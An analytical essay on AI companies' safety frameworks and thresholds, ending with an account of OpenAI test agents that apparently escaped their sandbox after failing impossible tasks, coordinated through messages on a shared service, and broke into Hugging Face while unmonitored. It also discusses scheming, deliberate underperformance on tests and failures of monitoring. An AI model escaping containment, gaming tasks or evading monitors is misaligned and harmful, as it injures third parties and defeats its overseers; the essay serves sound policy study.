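Karnofsky chose these abilities by criteria that exclude many other dangers, so some of the gaps in such a list are deliberate. The threat had to be plausible, the safeguards difficult, and the possible damage very large, with at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The ability also had to be one that might arrive fairly soon. He left out AI-assisted fraud, for example, because banks could respond to the early cases before the damage grew too large. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thought it might be better to watch for them and react than to commit in advance.

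### What the frameworks cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework and four others in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. In the table, a *misaligned* system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

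| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; faster AI research; AI that deceives its developers |
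| What the company assesses | Abilities, behaviour and safeguards, in a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" ability | Early-warning tests, with an alert set below each critical level |
| When a threshold takes effect | At release, and during internal use of the riskiest models; Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations | High: before release. Critical: during development too | Before general release, with security measures for the weights |
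| Unlisted risks | Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause "even in cases not covered" | OpenAI studies some further risks as research categories | Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm |

Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025. It added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

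Anthropic's sentence about a pause is the closest thing in the table to a default branch, but it is weak. It comes from an appendix about competitors. In one situation the appendix covers, where Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, the company promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. Strictly, the "cases not covered" are those outside such competitive situations. The wording is broad enough to allow a pause for a danger nobody has listed, but it doesn't require one.

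Anthropic has since delayed models at its own discretion. In November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training its next model until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can therefore pause without a trigger, but outsiders can't count on a pause that depends on its managers' judgement.

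OpenAI has removed categories from its list as well as added them. Its first framework, of December 2023, covered persuasion, with a top threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

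A similar risk returned a year later because of the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Those are also the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and must judge the risk acceptable before putting the model on the market. They must also search for other large-scale risks and assess any they find. This requirement is a kind of default branch, but it still depends on somebody recognising the risk.

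California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) lets companies set their own thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, assess catastrophic risks from internal use as well as release, and report serious safety incidents to the state. For a risk to count as catastrophic, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a listed cause: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a system evading its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes causes nobody had described, which a hospital's rule about the number of casualties would cover.

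### Why critics expect the lists to fail

Collman and colleagues wrote their review for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies list the dangers they can foresee. OpenAI based its first list on catastrophes it "could reasonably envision".
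2. A new model may have a dangerous ability that is not on the list. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed an unlisted one too.
3. A safeguard designed for the listed ability may not work against the unlisted one.
4. Tests can miss even a listed ability. A good result shows that a model can do something, but a poor one doesn't show that it can't, and a capable model might underperform on purpose.
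5. No company estimates how likely these failures are, so none can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

If all this is right, a company could follow its framework exactly and still build a model that causes a catastrophe.

Karnofsky concedes the first premise, accepting that risks nobody has thought of may prove more important than those on today's lists. An example of the second premise comes from Pistillo (2025), who points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that OpenAI wrote its 2023 list when its latest public model was GPT-4. Tests of a later model, o1, drew attention to a risk not on the list, *scheming*, in which a system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, which ran some of those tests.

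The fifth premise requires numbers, and it isn't obvious how anyone could calculate the chance of missing something they haven't thought of. Collman and colleagues would accept a guess if the company kept updating it. They also describe how investigators of accidents and near misses in the oil industry separate risks the company had documented from those it had not. An AI company that did this could report what share of its serious incidents had involved a listed threshold. The figure would reveal little about an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would show whether the list was keeping up with events.

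Anthropic has partly done this. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company has failed to detect severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and argues that its analysis of how misalignment could cause harm is sufficient. These estimates are in words, not numbers, and they concern hidden forms of a risk that is already listed.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is kinder to the existing triggers, which he thinks are clear and effective inside each company. His objection is that the frameworks concentrate on preventing a disaster and do little to prepare for one. He gives four scenarios for which they have no explicit trigger or response:

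- a cyberattack disrupts the safety systems of biological laboratories;
- people use large numbers of AI agents to commit crimes;
- a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is;
- long conversations with AI models cause serious psychological harm to vulnerable people.

In the first scenario, the harm spans two listed risks, and the teams responsible for each may not have planned together. In the third, a company would probably recognise that something was badly wrong, but cloud providers, governments and rival companies would also have to act. Mengesha expects them to hold the necessary conversations either for the first time during the crisis or without knowing how the others make decisions. He calls this lack of preparation the "robustness gap".

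His remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for those scenarios, including what they would do and with what resources. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, and participants could forfeit a bond if they failed to act on a trigger they had declared.

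A list of scenarios will be incomplete too. But a registry could also expose a plan that relies on others doing something they don't intend to do. Russia's ministers made this mistake about their own army in 1914, and Gamelin made it about the Dutch in 1940. Companies may still be reluctant to take part, because publishing a trigger limits their freedom to decide later.

Pistillo reports two more complaints, that the frameworks are too vague and that outsiders can't verify them. People could reasonably disagree, for instance, about when a model gives what OpenAI's first framework calls "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. British government guidance recommends thresholds specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has crossed them. A precise threshold is harder to evade but covers fewer cases, so making the triggers easier to check may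 leave out more dangers.

### Commitments that nobody wrote

Some people argue that companies should also adopt if-then commitments retroactively. They suggest that a cautious person writing in 2020 would probably have committed to pausing development if AI systems seemed to deceive their developers or pretended to share their aims. Researchers have since reported behaviour of this kind. Proponents of retroactive commitments argue that development continued partly because nobody had written this one down, and that companies should now act as if they had. They would apply it even if the behaviour didn't fully meet the description, because they think the time to pause is when a system looks as if it might be dangerous.

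Anthropic's documents give the argument some support. Its October 2024 policy described an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals as a future risk. Collman and colleagues note that within a couple of months Anthropic published research showing this behaviour in one of its own models. The experiment didn't show that the model could cause a catastrophe, but the behaviour was no longer only a future risk, and Anthropic had no rule about what should follow.

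The argument relies heavily on hindsight, however. Picking a trigger for 2020 is easy once we know what happened, and a real list from that year would have included some that turned out to be false alarms. Anthropic later withdrew a trigger it had set in 2023, which called for stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing.

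This may have been an honest correction, or it may have been what Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts, where the party that has to keep a promise finds a good reason to relax it as the time to keep it approaches. We can't tell which from the written reason alone. Retroactive commitments would avoid part of this problem, since a company can't redraft a promise to suit a model it has already built. But someone would have to choose which promises to imagine, and both supporters and opponents of a pause could pick those that favored their side.

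### Revisions, margins and partial lists

Companies can reply that they revise their frameworks as they learn. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Revision can fill a gap if somebody notices it in time. In its first framework, OpenAI also promised to look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge", but Collman and colleagues reply that this may be too late, because the first sign of a new danger could be the catastrophe itself. The early revisions were also slow. Anthropic took almost 13 months to issue its second version, and OpenAI took about 16.

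Another reply is that companies set their thresholds with a margin for error. In its first policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so a model should remain below the threshold even if the company scaled it up by that much. If the company tested again after every fourfold increase, a model that only just met this standard would still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5 at the next test. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company could not make such predictions with confidence, and it dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

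The company now has to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, whatever the individual tests show. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is an improvement, but the argument gets harder as models approach the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

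OpenAI has also acted before it had proof. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from early results for its Astra model that it could not rule out critical ability, and announced this within a day. Margins like these help when a model reaches a listed ability sooner than expected, but not when nobody is measuring the ability. They therefore address the critics' fourth premise but not the second.

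If-then commitments also protect people only if the safeguards are good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a reviewer of the 2025 version found its structure more sensible than the old one's. But the reviewer objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Karnofsky's main defence is that a partial list is better than none. He argues that companies aren't waiting for a complete analysis before they build more powerful systems, so they shouldn't wait for one before they commit to safeguards. This is persuasive if the alternative is to carry on without commitments, but the alternative Collman and colleagues have in mind is to stop when the estimated risk exceeds the benefits. They expect an honest estimate to show that it already does. Much of the disagreement is therefore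 about whether stopping is realistic, and a better list would not resolve it.

A partial list could be worse than none if people took it to be complete. A manager who sees that a model has crossed no threshold may conclude that it is safe, when she knows only that it hasn't failed the tests someone thought to run. The Indianapolis controllers were similarly confident about American 77 because their explanation fit what they could see.

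Karnofsky adds that one safeguard can protect against several dangers. A company that secures a model's weights because of biological weapons also stops thieves from using the model for other purposes, including ones nobody has listed. American nuclear stations get the same advantage from portable pumps. But securing the weights only protects against outsiders. It would not stop a company from losing control of a system that only its own staff had ever used, a risk that Collman and colleagues raise when they criticise Google DeepMind for classing automated AI research as a form of misuse.

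Pistillo proposes changing the triggers. Standards bodies would draw up a shared list of *precursory capabilities*, the component skills that make up more dangerous abilities, and companies would test for these instead of for each complete threat. This resembles the shift from event-based to symptom-based procedures in nuclear power, because one component might be a sign of several threats, including some that nobody had described.

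This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because reactor designers know which conditions keep the fuel from melting, whereas a model may reach the same harmful result by different routes. Collman and colleagues suggest that deep practical knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or skill at long-term planning and delegation might each be enough to develop an engineered pathogen. A company would have to monitor all three, but customers also want the last two in an AI system that manages projects. Triggers set low enough to give early warning would therefore fire for many useful models, and the company would be under pressure to raise them.

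## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind from an AI company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. Over the next three years, Anthropic's models came close enough to two of the policy's thresholds that the company had to decide what to do, and it removed the policy's main promise between the two decisions.

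### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic modeled the structure of the 2023 version on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a level of ability with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4.

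Anthropic promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. The promise covered a case that many plans leave out, in which people recognise the trigger but can't carry out the response.

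After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the policy and found four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others that it considered better, without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
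- It had not designed one group of tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

These were failures of execution, and Anthropic judged that they had posed minimal risk. The missing techniques matter most, because a model tested without them looks weaker than it is and can cross a threshold unnoticed. The late tests led Anthropic to extend the required testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

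### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, though it had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

The 2023 policy treated a threshold as either reached or not reached. The October 2024 version required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so the default response to ambiguous evidence was to act. The policy's clearest success came when the evidence was ambiguous and Anthropic followed this rule, putting safeguards into use before anyone had shown that the danger was real.

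Anthropic could act while still in doubt about Opus 4 because the safeguards were ready. Seven months earlier, it had described plans that included vetting some customers, using separate AI models to screen requests and answers as they were produced, searching past conversations for signs of misuse, and responding quickly to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. To protect the model's weights, more than one person would have to approve access to them. If Opus 4 was harmless, the mistake caused some extra work and led the model to refuse some legitimate questions.

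The safeguards were also slightly weaker than Anthropic had originally promised. Eight days before the release, it changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The standard already made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and to all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and protecting a company from its own skilled staff is very hard, but the change relaxed the standard in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it.

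### How version 3.0 replaced the pause

The same kind of doubt soon arose about AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic had set two thresholds for it. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. If a model crossed the lower one, Anthropic had to identify the main ways the model might pursue goals of its own and explain how the company had dealt with them.

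On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, though it admitted that the possibility was becoming hard to rule out. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. So Anthropic again did much of what the policy required for a model past the threshold, without settling whether the model had passed it.

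Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons: the evidence about thresholds was often ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone would find it very hard to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels.

These reasons are stronger together. In May 2025, ambiguity had led only to extra safeguards because Anthropic had them ready. Higher thresholds called for protection that no company had built, so under the old rule, doubt about one of these thresholds would have meant a pause until somebody resolved the doubt or built the protection. If the model turned out to be safe, Anthropic would have lost months of development for nothing while its rivals carried on.

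Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise with several weaker ones. Anthropic would publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out its goals for safety work, and regular Risk Reports covering all its models. The policy separated what Anthropic planned to do alone from what it thought every developer should have to do. It also kept a promise to delay development, but only in certain competitive situations.

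The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and much of it depends on what the company considers a strong argument. He did see some value in the Risk Reports, and in the requirement that Anthropic get approval for big advances in capability from senior executives, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

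Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with *Time*. He said that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", since the world is no safer if one developer stops and the rest carry on. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts this logic but finds it worrying. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The article does not claim that this growth caused the change, but it had made a pause more expensive.

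Other defenders point out that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. So it did not technically break its promise. But it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself, and people who chose to work there or support it partly for that reason have a fair complaint. GovAI thought on balance that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

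Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and the earlier policy included an exception for it. Anthropic withdrew the promise in advance, although it could have kept the promise and invoked the exception if a particular rival forced it to. Invoking the exception would have meant explaining publicly, at the time, which rival and which danger it had in mind.

Anthropic removed the branch before any event had triggered it, so the withdrawal is neither a missing branch nor a false match. It fits Kydland and Prescott's account of promises that people relax as the time to keep them approaches.

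### What counts as twice the pace

Anthropic published the first Risk Report with version 3.0. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", the lowest of its four ratings, because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate the necessary work. METR reviewed the report and found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Sixteen people who use a model every day may well notice weaknesses that tests miss. But they work for the company that made it, and the result of such a small survey can depend on how two or three of them interpret a question. Anthropic had replaced a promise with a report on the grounds that the evidence was hard to interpret, and the report contained little evidence on this point.

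The threshold was also unclear. In version 3.0, it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI systems improve or the productivity of the researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant the rate of improvement. Anthropic presented this as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. In May, the company revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

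The choice of threshold makes a large difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model later told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR put the increase in the pace of improvement at about 1.9 times. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. By its staff's estimates, Anthropic would have been far past a productivity threshold, but it was close to the one it chose.

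By the autumn there were two ways to meet the threshold, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out from the policy's text. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it through its overall pace, if three conditions hold:

1. Its models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. The comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
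2. It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and not just extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The second route resembles the symptom-based procedures in nuclear power stations, because it measures what is happening to the whole organisation and doesn't require anyone to identify a single model as the cause. It is harder to apply than reading a temperature gauge, because how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI can't be observed and has to be estimated.

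### How close Anthropic was

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

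The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A threshold needs a number, but the danger does not change suddenly when the factor reaches 2. Under the rule Anthropic followed in 2025, a result this close would have counted as a reason to act.

On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, METR published a broader study of the pace of research at Anthropic. The company gave METR internal surveys, data on computing power and scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the findings at length, and they are relevant to each of the three conditions.

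Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including unreleased models raised the estimate, which had been about 1.7 with released models only.

METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its spending on training faster than before. Staff said that AI mostly helped people with their research and did little of it entirely on its own.

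METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not sure, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

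Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's word about whether a safety threshold has been crossed.

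### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so American law required it to file a prospectus describing the risks to investors and to amend the prospectus when something important changed. Zinner compares the successive versions with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the testing and safety document that Anthropic published with its newest model.

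| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

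The last two entries are compatible because the card is about one model and the amendment is about the company's pace. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its researchers. If the threshold had applied only to individual models, nothing would have triggered it in November.

The policy allows Anthropic to act when it expects the pace of AI progress to double, as well as when it observes a doubling. This is useful because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the company has already done the research that caused it and may be using the resulting models to build the next ones.

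Expectations are also easier to distort than measurements. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It removed its forecasts, among other material, from METR's report. The company reached an awkward conclusion a few days before selling shares, which makes the conclusion more believable. But a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could lower its forecasts, and outsiders would find that just as hard to detect.

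The trigger therefore worked in November, but Anthropic also admitted that it had overlooked an earlier acceleration. That amounts to a missed trigger, although the filings Zinner quotes do not make clear when the acceleration happened or whether it was large enough to matter. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination on the company's news or policy pages, so a reader who followed only those pages would have missed it.

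### What the policy prescribed and what Anthropic added

Meeting this threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. In the second amendment, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was also considering updating the policy to keep humans in control of how it develops models.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several new measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The table compares them with what the policy already contained.

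| Measure | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Record all critical development work, and use AI to search the records for threats from people or from AI systems | A plan in the policy |
| Pursue ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models have dangerous aims | A plan in the policy |
| Describe progress in Risk Reports, subject to outside review | The policy |
| Delay the next training run from November to January | A new decision |
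| Move more than 100 additional staff to safety work | A new decision |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | A new decision, which Amodei called an experiment |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises a delay only in the competitive situations described in its appendix. Amodei did not rely on that promise. According to Mathur, he said the company had raised the standard of safety and security it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models. The policy had stated since April that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so the delay was consistent with it, but Anthropic could have paused without that provision.

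Anthropic had listed the event and written a response to it, but that response consisted of watching more closely and doing more safety research. When the event happened, the company's leaders thought they should also slow down, so the measures that slowed development were all improvised. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry in this situation, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

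Anthropic's improvised response was more cautious than its statements had suggested. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concluded from the October prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally announced a delay of at least six weeks, despite strong financial reasons not to. It had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

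Supporters of judgement over rules can fairly cite this as evidence for their view. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, Amodei cites other costly decisions, such as an earlier delay to Mythos and strict filters on biology. He was answering the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company for abandoning its promise to slow or stop. But a company that judges well when considering a six-week delay may judge differently if it needs to delay for a year.

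The 14-day wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, losing only the new model's improvements over it. They can also use the new model for safety and security work once it is cleared for internal use. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every month or two. At that rate, a two-week wait would take up a modest part of the time before the next model arrived. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which could keep researchers at least one model behind.

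He still thinks a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants a law barring any company from training or deploying a model that crosses certain thresholds unless its safeguards have kept up. This rule would be close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in 2026. A law would answer Kaplan's objection, since competitors would have to stop as well, and Anthropic could no longer revise the rule on its own.

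## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the events of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with an event that its safety framework did not cover, and then with one that it did. In July, models that the company was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A few weeks later, in August, early tests suggested that a different model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. Because OpenAI handled both events under the same rules, they are easier to compare than most of the earlier cases, although the first changed how the company handled the second.

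### The High and Critical levels

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose categories in which the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what was possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to put right. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

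Each category has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. For cyberattacks, the levels work like this:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
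| During development | Security controls; also safeguards against misaligned behaviour if OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |

The Critical column prescribes a halt because OpenAI had not yet worked out what protection such a model would need, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A halt is a reasonable placeholder because a company can specify it without knowing what the danger will look like, but it is also the response a company will least want to carry out.

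The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advises on whether a model has reached a level and whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

### From the first alert to the breach

The breach happened during a test of how well two models could exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research prototype, which did most of the damage. Both ran as agents, which can use tools and carry out long series of actions on their own. They ran inside a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the safeguards it uses in its products in order to measure the models' full ability.

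Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents looked for a way to cheat, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

- *27 June*: a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. The on-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop.
- *5 July*: a second alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents shared. Investigators found that somebody had taken control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about, and let hacking tests resume on 7 July.
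- *8 July*: agents reached the internet by another route.
- *11 to 13 July*: they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service.
- *16 July*: Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.
- *19 and 20 July*: a third alert led OpenAI to discover that its own models were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face and stopped the test.

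By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could not tell whose model was behind the attack.

The staff who saw the first alert had a plausible explanation, since agents in a hacking test could be expected to hack things. The staff who investigated the second alert wrongly treated the problem as only faulty software, so they blocked the flaw and reported it to the manufacturer. That was the right response to the flaw, but the agents were still looking for a way out, and they found one the day after the tests resumed. The agents had also been leaving messages for one another on the shared service, and OpenAI's report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what this meant. It adds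 that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### What the framework required during testing

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for cyberattacks. The prototype was more capable, but it can't have been rated higher, because OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

At the High level, the framework required security controls during development, including continuous monitoring of security logs by on-call staff. That monitoring raised the alerts, but the framework had no rule about which alerts should end a test, so the staff had to use their judgement.

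The framework also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as limits on internet access and a second AI system monitoring the agents, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase it does not define. The more natural reading is that a test comes before deployment, and the framework contains no instruction for staff to treat it otherwise. One could still argue that a large hacking test with many agents counts.

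The framework asked testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, since refusals make a model look less capable than it is. This is a good rule for measuring ability, but it also means that OpenAI runs its most capable models with the fewest restraints before it knows how dangerous they are. The framework's levels apply once a test has shown what a model can do. Here the test itself caused the harm, so the breach was a missed trigger.

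OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described something very close to what happened in July but did not attach a response to it. The FAA's analysts had done much the same with suicide hijackings. The framework's entry for High cyber ability warns that models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. It also lists two related abilities, acting alone over long periods and undermining safeguards, but as subjects for research. Their main consequence for a model at the High level was a more demanding report on its safeguards.

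Version 2 also gave less priority to safety drills, because OpenAI preferred to test its safeguards continuously by attacking them. Such attacks can show whether a sandbox holds, but a drill might have shown how the on-call staff would respond to an ambiguous alert.

OpenAI had another system that could have helped, which monitors a model's written reasoning as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not applied it to every run in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company did not monitor the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring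 plan depended on the company's expectations about which runs were dangerous, although Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected".

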